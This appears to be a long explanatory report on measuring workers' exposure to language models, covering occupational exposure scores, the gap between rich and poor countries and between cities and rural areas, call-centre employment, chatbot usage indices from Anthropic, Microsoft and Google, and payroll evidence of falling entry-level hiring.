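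Occupational scores also do not capture differences between women and men in the same occupation. The OECD gives the example of a woman in a junior scientific post and a more experienced male colleague, who have the same score although their jobs and use of AI may differ. It cites a Danish survey in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. Seo and Chung's *When AI Met Gender* argues that research on women and AI relies too heavily on occupational exposure and overlooks, for instance, that women with caring duties have less time to learn new tools.

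### Old models and raters who disagree

Some of the scores are old. When Eloundou and colleagues labelled the tasks, the public models were from the GPT-3.5 family, although early access to GPT-4 also influenced the researchers. Frank and colleagues still used the scores in 2026. By then, much of the added software that was hypothetical in the rubric was on sale, and models could operate other programs themselves. In the ten-task example, if ordinary chatbots can now do what once needed added software, α rises from 0.3 to 0.7 with no change in the job. Some tasks in the "no exposure" category will have become feasible too, so ζ is no longer a safe upper limit.

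Newer estimates suggest that exposure has grown. In 2023 the human raters judged that 2.3% of occupations had at least half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and 47.3% with all possible software. The 2026 simulation by Wan and colleagues put the share at 47% for people working with a chatbot. It used a different test of a substantial time saving, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

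GPT-4 and the human raters also disagreed more than the headline figures suggest. They gave the same answer about whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that category, so two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and the human raters' was only 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 picked out about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed. Agreement was better on β, with a correlation of 0.59, and improved further when the researchers averaged the tasks into occupations. The broad ranking of occupations is therefore more reliable than the labels on individual tasks.

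Some disagreements arose because raters usually judged a general activity without knowing which job it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails a confirmation. The choice of weights also produced odd results, such as fairly high scores for barbers when the calculation ignored how important each task was to the job.

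Comparisons between indexes give mixed results. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although he used entirely different instructions. Ratings from the reasoning models he tested correlated above 0.8 with one another, but language models learn from much the same text and may share mistakes about what a job involves. Schaal also reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's patent scores and the ability-based index, and little relation between indexes made before language models spread and those made after.

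### The offshoring forecast

The best-known precedent for exposure scores is *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007), which ranked 817 occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad. The scores depended mainly on whether the work had to be done at a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. Data entry scored 100, while child care was among the jobs that could not be moved. Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, later estimated about 25% using several methods, which gave the same result for 70% to 80% of jobs.

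Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, found no relationship between Blinder's scores and later job growth across 414 occupations. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a breakdown of the 26 occupations in Blinder's top group for which Ozimek had data. Of these, 15 had gained jobs and 11, including data entry, had lost them. The 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs.

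Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a freelance hiring platform that benefits from enthusiasm for remote work, but his employment figures come from the US Census Bureau. They cover only about one of the two decades that Blinder had in mind. They also show that working from home grew most in the jobs Blinder considered easiest to move abroad, so his ranking did identify jobs that could be done remotely. Employers had used the new technology to let Americans work remotely instead of hiring abroad. Anthropic cites this episode as a reason for humility about measures of exposure to AI.

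Defenders of exposure scores reply that the scores were never forecasts. Blinder wrote that he did not estimate how many jobs would actually move, and that readers should not treat his scores as probabilities. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when firms will adopt language models, or separate tasks that a model would take over from those it would help with. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect, because costs, poor internet access and public resistance may prevent its use.

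This reply answers the charge that the forecasts failed, but it also limits how much the scores can help establish who loses first. If exposure predicts neither job losses nor their timing, the state of the job market in exposed occupations can neither confirm nor refute the scores. Researchers can test a more modest claim, that people use language models most in the occupations with high scores. Schaal cites an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that found a correlation above 0.7 between use and the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

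## Exposure in rich countries, poor countries and regions

Researchers also use occupation scores to compare countries and regions. On these measures, rich countries are more exposed than poor ones, and large cities are more exposed than rural areas. But the standard method assumes that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. It also doesn't account for whether they have the internet access needed to benefit from a language model.

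### From an occupation score to a country figure

To calculate a country's average exposure, researchers multiply each occupation's score by its share of employment and add up the results. Suppose two countries have only three kinds of job, and country B has more clerks and fewer manual workers than country A. The scores and shares are invented.

| Occupation | Score | Share of jobs in country A | Share of jobs in country B |
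|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.6 | 5% | 15% |
| Professionals | 0.4 | 15% | 15% |
| Farm and manual workers | 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

Country A: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.17

Country B: 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.22

Country B is more exposed only because it has more clerks. The ILO calculates its headline figures with a simpler version of this sum, counting an occupation as 1 if it falls in any of the four exposure gradients and 0 otherwise. The total is then the share of workers in exposed occupations. If clerks and professionals both count as exposed, it is 20% in country A and 30% in country B.

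### The gap between rich and poor countries

For its 2025 estimates, the ILO applied its exposure scores to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries (*How might generative AI impact different occupations?*). About a quarter of the world's workers were in exposed occupations. The share was 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income countries.

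The gap in exposure between women and men was widest in Europe and Central Asia. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) attributes this to the many women in clerical jobs there and the wide use of digital technology. Only the clerical jobs directly affect the ILO's figures, because the ILO gives an occupation the same score whatever technology a country uses. In high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women were in the highest exposure category, nearly three times the share of men.

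More recent ILO publications give somewhat different figures. The ILO brief on women puts exposure at 41% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, while *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) puts it at about 32% and 15%. Both show higher exposure in high-income countries, but the size of the gap is less certain.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that the gap comes mainly from jobs with a higher risk of automation (Gradients 3 and 4). These make up about 8% of employment worldwide but less than 3% in low-income countries. Another 17% of the world's workers are in Gradients 1 and 2, where the researchers expect the technology to complement workers more often. These jobs are more evenly spread across countries.

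Graduates have similar exposure in poor and rich countries, with 32.5% in exposed occupations in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. Poor countries are less exposed largely because fewer people there have degrees and office jobs. Those who have them tend to be relatively well off. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth.

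These estimates are less precise for countries without detailed occupational data. The researchers had survey data on individual workers for 50 of their 135 countries, and some of those surveys recorded only broad occupational groups. Where detail was missing, they used the average exposure within each group from a country with similar jobs, income, internet use and population.

### The same job title, different work

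The ILO based its exposure scores on the tasks of Polish workers. A secretary in Laos therefore gets the same score as one in Japan, even if the secretary in Laos mostly handles paper files and the one in Japan mostly writes reports on a computer.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tested this assumption with two international surveys that ask people what they do at work. The OECD's PIAAC survey covers mostly richer countries, and the World Bank's STEP survey covers cities in low- and middle-income ones. Together they provide data on 46 countries. The correction had three steps:

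1. For each occupational group in each country, the researchers measured how much people use computers, do routine manual work, deal with other people and do nonroutine analytical work, such as reading reports and solving unfamiliar problems.
2. They estimated how these four measures relate to the ILO's exposure scores across all the countries.
3. They used that relationship to predict a new score for each group in each country, then weighted the new scores by employment as before.

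People in developing countries did substantially fewer analytical tasks and more manual ones than people in the same occupational group in rich countries. After the correction, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The researchers conclude that standard scores overstate exposure in poorer countries, so the gap between rich and poor countries is wider than those scores suggest. The correction also lowers the estimate of possible benefits in poorer countries, because the researchers regard analytical tasks as the main candidates for complementary use.

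The evidence for poorer countries is indirect. Many people in the STEP survey left questions unanswered, and an average of 38% did not answer those about reading. The researchers therefore used answers about computer use to estimate all the other tasks in STEP countries, assuming that computer use was related to those tasks in the same way as in PIAAC countries. The finding that workers in STEP countries do less analysis thus depends heavily on their lower computer use. There is some support for this method, since an earlier study that used it found that its estimates correlated strongly with people's direct answers. But the STEP data date from 2012 to 2016, and computer use has probably increased since then, so the correction may now be too large.

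### Who can benefit without internet access

Many workers in poor countries whom a language model could help are not online. In Mali, 12% of workers have exposed jobs, but only 1.2% have both an exposed job and internet access. Shop assistants, who could use a model to manage stock or answer customers' questions, make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

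Across 49 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler counted 441.8 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2. The workers in 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15%, had no internet access and so could not benefit from using AI to complement their work. The true number is probably higher, because good data are missing for many of the poorest countries. This part of the study also does not cover China.

People in jobs with a higher risk of automation are more likely to be online. In low-income countries 13.2% of graduates have such jobs, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. The researchers conclude that poor countries may lose jobs to AI before they see gains in productivity.

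This conclusion is more convincing about the gains than about the losses. The surveys mostly record whether a household is online or whether a person uses the internet outside work, and for 18 countries the researchers had to predict access with a statistical model. A clerk's internet connection at home does not determine whether her employer can automate her job. Foreign clients can also stop sending work to a country regardless of its workers' internet access.

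Office jobs gave many women and young people in today's rich countries a way into steady employment. If language models take over much of this work, poorer countries may never create such jobs in large numbers, an outcome that Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler call a "white-collar bypass". The small number of clerks employed there today might keep their jobs. The loss would fall on people who might have held such jobs in the future, and who would not appear in any count of displaced workers.

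### Cities and rural areas

Within countries, exposure is highest in large cities. The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) counted workers as exposed if generative AI could halve the time needed for at least a fifth of their tasks. By this measure, 32% of urban workers were exposed, compared with 21% elsewhere. The gap exceeded 17 percentage points in Colombia, Greece and Romania. The share was about 45% in Stockholm and Prague but 13% in Cauca, a rural region of Colombia, according to an OECD (2024) press release.

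Cities are more exposed mainly because of their industries and their workers' education. Finance, information technology, education and health care all have high exposure scores. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that, among people of the same age, sex and education in the same sector, living in a city raised the odds of having a job in Gradients 3 and 4 rather than one with little or no exposure by about 27%. Education made a far larger difference to those odds.

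This pattern is the opposite of the one for industrial robots, which displaced workers mainly in places such as Detroit. The OECD found that earlier automation in general mostly affected manufacturing regions and areas outside large cities. Studies of voting in the US counties most exposed to AI therefore mostly cover different places from studies of robots.

In regional estimates the OECD published in July 2026, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations ranged from about 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London, according to HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market*. No region exceeded 48% in the 2024 estimates, but those used a different measure, so the gap does not show how much exposure rose. The new measure is stricter in that AI must be able to automate or assist with more than half of a job's tasks. But it also seems to include technology that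 is not yet in use, since City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* describes the jobs as exposed "either now or in the near future". City AM also reports that the data are from 2022.

The Greater London Authority's *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly found that the city's workforce is more exposed than any other UK region's because so many people in London do knowledge-intensive work. Businesses reported that AI was affecting broadly the roles one would expect from the ILO index, but the report found limited evidence of changes in staff numbers. Demand may be weakening for some administrative and professional roles.

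Employer surveys also suggest that the most exposed workers may not be the first to lose their jobs. *The employment impact of AI*, a December 2026 OECD brief based on surveys in 14 countries, reports that few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts. The risk appeared greater for low-skilled and early-career workers, even though exposure generally rises with education. In a city like London, receptionists could therefore lose work before lawyers.

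A large city may also recover more easily than a region that depends on one industry. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026) finds that total employment in a region often recovers from imports or new technology within several years. But the new jobs are typically in other activities and go to new arrivals, while many displaced workers stay unemployed for long periods or stop looking for work.

### Call centres

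Much of the work in call centres is conversation and typing, which language models can do. Companies in rich countries have moved a lot of this work abroad, and the Philippines is one of the main destinations. The ILO classes more than 40% of women's employment there as exposed. If high exposure led directly to job losses, the Philippines would be a likely place to see them.

In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The company has figures for 70 quarters since 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

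In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Its trade association, IBPAP, reported that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). In Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years (Jamaica Gleaner, *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026). The three figures count different things.

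| Source | Who is counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | Down 5.3% since December 2023 |
| IBPAP | Workers in Philippine contact centres and business process firms | Up about 60,000 in 2025, to 1.68 million |
| Jamaica Gleaner | Workers in Jamaica's whole outsourcing sector | Down by a third in two years, to about 40,000 |

The global and Philippine figures can both be correct. Job losses in rich countries can outweigh growth in the Philippines, particularly if some of the work is moving there. The Philippine total also includes business process work, such as handling accounts for foreign clients, so it could rise even if fewer people were answering phones.

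None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Revelio Labs comes closest by comparing call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in both moved together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation, but something else that affected only call centres could have produced the same pattern. In Jamaica, the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers.

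AI may have affected employment in the Philippines even though the industry there is growing. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without automation. The industry has lowered its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but he thinks the original target was probably too ambitious because it required growth of 9.6% a year. Proposals in the United States to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also reduce hiring.

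AI might even increase demand for Philippine workers if it makes their service cheaper, as in the earlier calculation with elastic demand. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that better translation also makes it easier to trade labour between countries. However, foreign companies may instead use AI to handle the same number of calls with fewer people. The chief executive of TaskUs, a call-centre operator, has said the company expects AI agents to be able to cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

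Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely move into better-paid office jobs, although the number of those jobs is still growing. Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

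## Records of which jobs language models are used for

Exposure scores estimate what language models could do at work, and the companies that run the models have records of what people ask the models to do. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have each matched large samples of users' conversations to the work that O*NET lists for each occupation. The records show some use of language models in most occupations, but very few occupations where people use them for most of the work.

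### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic publishes its figures as the Anthropic Economic Index. Its researchers sample conversations from the Claude.ai chatbot and from the API, the interface other firms use to build Claude into their own software. Claude then answers set questions about the anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or a personal matter (Anthropic 2026, *Economic primitives*). The classification also assigns each conversation to an O*NET task. The researchers see only the totals.

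Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the February 2026 sample, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). By then, about 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks represented in the data.

This method identifies the task but not the user's job. If a shop owner asks Claude to repair her website, the conversation counts towards web development. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed users for its June report, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many managers evidently use Claude for work that O*NET lists under other occupations.

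### Sorting automating from complementary use

The index sorts conversations into five patterns, two of which it classes as automating use and three as complementary use. The automating patterns are "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task such as translating a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user asks for changes to the result, such as a more casual version of an edited email. In the complementary patterns, the user works through a task with the model, has it check their own work, or uses it to learn.

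A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from working together, and studies classify them differently. Anthropic's first study classed 43% of use as automating. Google's study of 14.7 million interactions with its Gemini models in April 2026 found that attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about nonroutine thinking tasks (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*). Google's definition is narrower, and its figure excludes routine tasks. The study also excludes businesses' use of the paid Gemini API, where automating use is probably most common. Anthropic finds that requests through its own API, which include automated replies to customers with billing problems, are far more likely to be directive than chats are.

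Google found that people used Gemini in 68% of occupations, but for only 21% of the tasks in the median occupation with any use. Iscenko and colleagues found use for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists.

### What the user wants and what the model does

*Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), classified 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It recorded the user's goal separately from the model's action. If someone asks why a dishwasher leaks, for example, the goal is to repair an appliance and the model's action is to explain a technical matter. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the model's action had no work activity in common.

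They then gave each occupation an "applicability score". Each activity that makes up at least 0.05% of use adds its importance to the job, multiplied by the share of conversations in which the model completed the request and by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up half of a job, the model completes 80% of requests, and it can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 50% of conversations, the activity adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score. Media and communication workers averaged 0.38, and home health aides and nursing assistants averaged 0.04.

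These scores had little relation to pay (a correlation of 0.13), whereas Google found that use rises steeply with an occupation's earnings. The two studies measure different things. Microsoft's score depends on whether AI can help with a job's activities, regardless of who asks for the help. Google compared the amount of use matched to an occupation with the number of people employed in it. Shop workers, for example, score a fairly high 0.30 on Microsoft's measure, but retail sales is among the most under-represented occupations in Google's data.

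These records, like exposure scores, are not forecasts of job losses. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the number of bank tellers grew after cash machines took over one of their core tasks, because banks opened more branches.

The Copilot data are now old, but Microsoft has repeated the analysis with the version it sells to businesses. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of this version's use in February 2026 was for work. Nearly a quarter of requests were to edit text, and the model mostly assisted with the user's task.

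### Observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined the index with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues in March 2026. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could feasibly speed it up and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Use that automates a task gets full weight, and use that complements a worker gets half. The researchers then weight each task by the share of working time it takes.

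| Task | Share of working time | Use seen | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 40% | Automating | 1 | 40% |
| Answering emails | 30% | Complementary | 0.5 | 15% |
| Visiting suppliers | 30% | None | 0 | 0% |
| **Observed exposure** | | | | **55%** |

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. Customer service representatives followed at 70.1% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*), and data entry keyers scored 67%. Cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics were among the 30% of workers whose occupations scored zero.

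A zero means that a job's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's data to be counted, so some people in these jobs may still use AI. Iscenko and colleagues found car technicians and industrial mechanics using Gemini to interpret test results and trace wiring faults, often with photographs.

Computer and mathematical occupations were 94% exposed in theory, but their observed exposure was 33%. Part of this gap comes from work that people could give to Claude but don't. For instance, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but the researchers never saw Claude do it. Legal limits, human review and the need for special software may slow adoption. Counting complementary use at half weight also widens the gap, since an occupation that used Claude as a complement for every task would score at most 50%.

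The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly slower employment growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The original feasibility scores have no such relationship with the projections. Because these are forecasts, the relationship doesn't show that people in exposed occupations have lost jobs.

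The researchers had to decide how much use was enough and how heavily to weight automation. Anthropic reports that other reasonable choices produced almost the same ranking of occupations. But every version relies on Claude's data, so the test cannot show whether another company's records would give the same ranking.

### Workers in the most exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory used a US household survey from the three months before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with zero exposure. The share of women was 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed group than in the unexposed one, the share of white workers was 11 points higher, and the share of Asian workers was nearly double. Average pay in the most exposed group was 47% higher, and 17.4% of its workers had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

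The higher share of women probably reflects customer service and office work. The averages therefore combine well-paid programmers with much lower-paid clerks, and the two groups may have very different savings and prospects if they lose their jobs. In the same paper, the researchers found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they did find some signs of slower hiring of young people.

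### Who uses language models at work

Surveys can show who the users are. Counts and colleagues cite two US surveys. One found that 23% of workers used AI for work every week in 2024, and the other, a Gallup poll, put weekly use at 19% in 2025. Gallup's figure rises to 40% when it includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year, so the result depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to be counted.

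Use in Europe was lower. Devdiscourse's *Uneven AI adoption and persistent gender gap in global workforce* (2026) summarises an analysis by Golo Henseke and colleagues of a survey of more than 36,000 workers in 35 countries. About 12% had used generative AI at work in 2024, ranging from under 3% to about 25% by country. Use was higher among people in exposed occupations, those with more education and those with more say over how they worked.

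Men used it more than women, especially in highly exposed occupations, and differences in education and job roles did not explain the gap. Yet women are more likely than men to work in the occupations with the highest observed exposure. Anthropic's survey suggests that women also use it differently. Among about 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their Claude use, the share of automating sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Women more often worked through a task with Claude in several steps. But only 12% of these respondents were women, and the survey covered regular Claude users, so the result may not hold for women in general.

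The evidence on age is less direct, because the indices classify conversations without recording users' ages. Anthropic asked about work experience instead, and people with at least 15 years of it gave estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year of work. Many of the experienced workers said AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context their jobs required. These opinions about what AI can do don't establish that older workers use it less.

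Language model use rises with national wealth. Google found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.9% more use per person, although several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East match Western Europe. The gap between countries is not closing in Anthropic's data, where the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the population-adjusted total in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier.

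Anthropic reports that people in lower-income countries tend to use Claude more for automation, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks. In Google's records, data entry, bookkeeping and typing make up a larger share of work use outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while financial analysis and software development make up a larger share within it. Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but AI use there may lean more towards replacing routine office work.

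### Whether non-users are spared or left behind

People who don't use AI could miss out on its benefits. In the March index report, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for country, model and purpose. Practice may make people better at using AI, which would give early users a lasting advantage. But people who got little from Claude may have quit and so be missing from the experienced group, and Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

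Pay shows a similar pattern but is even harder to interpret. *Just 5% of workers have this skill, according to Google* (Fore, 2026) reports that the few workers fluent in AI were 4.5 times as likely to have a higher salary. This may be because well-paid workers have more reason to learn to use AI, or have employers who pay for the tools. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that 76% of employed users with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions.

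A customer service representative can lose her job to AI without ever using it, if her employer uses the API to answer customers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where AI is used to automate work. A bartender is less likely to be replaced directly, but he may face more competition for his job if office jobs become scarce. When young women could no longer become telephone operators, many took restaurant jobs instead.

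In Anthropic's survey, the people who automate most were more optimistic than other users about their pay and job security. Only 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, which also suggests that some costs fall on people outside the user data.

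### One company's customers and changing products

Each index describes the customers of one company. Claude attracts programmers. Computer and mathematical workers, the group that includes them, made up about 30% of Anthropic's survey respondents but only 4% of US employment. This is partly why programming ranks highest in observed exposure. ChatGPT users do more writing, so an index built on their conversations might rank writers higher. None of the records show whether the user kept the model's answer or whether the answer saved any time.

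Changes in products can also look like changes in work. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, as programmers moved to Claude Code, a tool that can do long tasks by itself. The typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat products, but a single instruction in Claude Code. Anthropic changed its sampling and classification for the June 2026 report to keep up with such changes, which makes comparisons with earlier reports less reliable. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the index since 26 June. The published scores for observed exposure are based on older conversations, from August and November 2025.

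The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Heavy use across many occupations makes a product attractive to customers, and evidence that AI mostly assists workers may reduce pressure for regulation. Outside researchers cannot read the conversations to check how the companies classified them. Anthropic and Microsoft do publish their scores by occupation, so others can test whether they predict later changes in jobs and pay.

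## Payroll and hiring records, and the fall in entry-level jobs

Payroll records list month by month who works for a firm, in what job and for what pay. They come closer to showing whether anyone lost a job or failed to get one than exposure scores and usage records, which cannot show either. The most prominent American study of such records found that employment of people in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. Economists disagree about the cause, because higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a pandemic hiring boom affected many of the same jobs.

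### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients together employ over 26 million US workers. They published their first results in August 2025, and the August 2026 version covers the period to June 2026. Changes in ADP's client list could look like changes in employment, so they included only firms with records for every month since January 2021. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. About 30% of job titles were missing, and where possible they filled the gap with the same worker's title from another month.

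They sorted occupations into exposure quintiles using GPT-4's β scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment across all ages rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. Suppose each of these two groups of occupations had 100 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026 the exposed group had 89 and the other had 110. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have had 110, so its employment relative to that level was

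0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81,

a shortfall of 19%. This does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, job growth in the three less exposed quintiles offset most of the losses in the two most exposed. Those two quintiles had about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start, so the group's total employment changed by roughly 0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10%, or −2%. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

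Older workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%. This is evidence against any explanation in which a whole occupation declines, because older workers do the same kinds of job as younger ones. It is weaker evidence against explanations that apply mainly to new recruits, such as a general hiring freeze.

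Employment fell more on average for young women than for young men, because more women work in the exposed occupations that shrank. Among young workers in the most exposed quintile, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, and least in the states with the lowest use.

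### Fewer hires, little change in pay

Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to language models as in the least exposed, but hiring slowed more in the exposed occupations. A wave of layoffs would instead have raised departures there. The first harm therefore seems to fall on applicants, whereas the dial telephone did most harm to women who already worked as operators.

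A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young people in exposed occupations more than others. Many of these jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and the number of workers aged 22 to 25 depends heavily on how many are hired each year. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is small and its employment more volatile.

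Base pay, adjusted for inflation, changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations. To allow for changes in who was employed, the researchers also looked at two narrower groups. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

These figures exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change wages. In Autor and Thompson's expertise model, automating difficult tasks lowers pay and automating easy ones raises it, so the two effects could roughly cancel out if AI does some of both.

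### Automating use and textbook knowledge

The researchers then compared employment with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They measured each occupation's share of automating use, share of complementary use and total use, and estimated how each was separately related to employment growth. At ages 22 to 25, growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points in every older group. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young people's employment, but at ages 41 to 49 growth was 2.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use.

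This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part. Higher interest rates would reduce hiring in many office jobs, but there is no obvious reason they would do so mainly where people use Claude to complete tasks. The result for young workers also held with later releases of the Claude data, at about 8 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. A new accountant knows the rules for recording a transaction, while a senior accountant also knows from experience which clients' figures need a second look. If a language model can apply the rules, the firm has less reason to hire the beginner, and the senior accountant can get more done.

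To test this, the researchers scored each occupation's need for codified knowledge from the formal education it requires and from content such as mathematics and law. They scored tacit knowledge from required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young people was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect a poor job market for graduates.

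Frank and colleagues provide some evidence against the explanation that entry-level jobs fell because AI made textbook knowledge less valuable. They used three million university syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's courses overlapped with tasks that language models can do. If the explanation were right, graduates with a large overlap should have done worse after ChatGPT's release. Instead, these graduates found their first jobs slightly sooner and had slightly higher estimated pay. However, students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways the data do not record.

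### Education, the pandemic boom and the choice of firms

The table shows how the result changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for other differences between occupations. It compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed quintiles, using data from firms with records since January 2018. The first figure is close to the 19% shortfall, but it comes from a different calculation that leaves out the three middle quintiles.

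| Differences accounted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Education makes the largest difference to the estimated gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap and makes the estimate too imprecise to rule out no gap. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, the same comparison shrinks the gap from −19 to −6 points.

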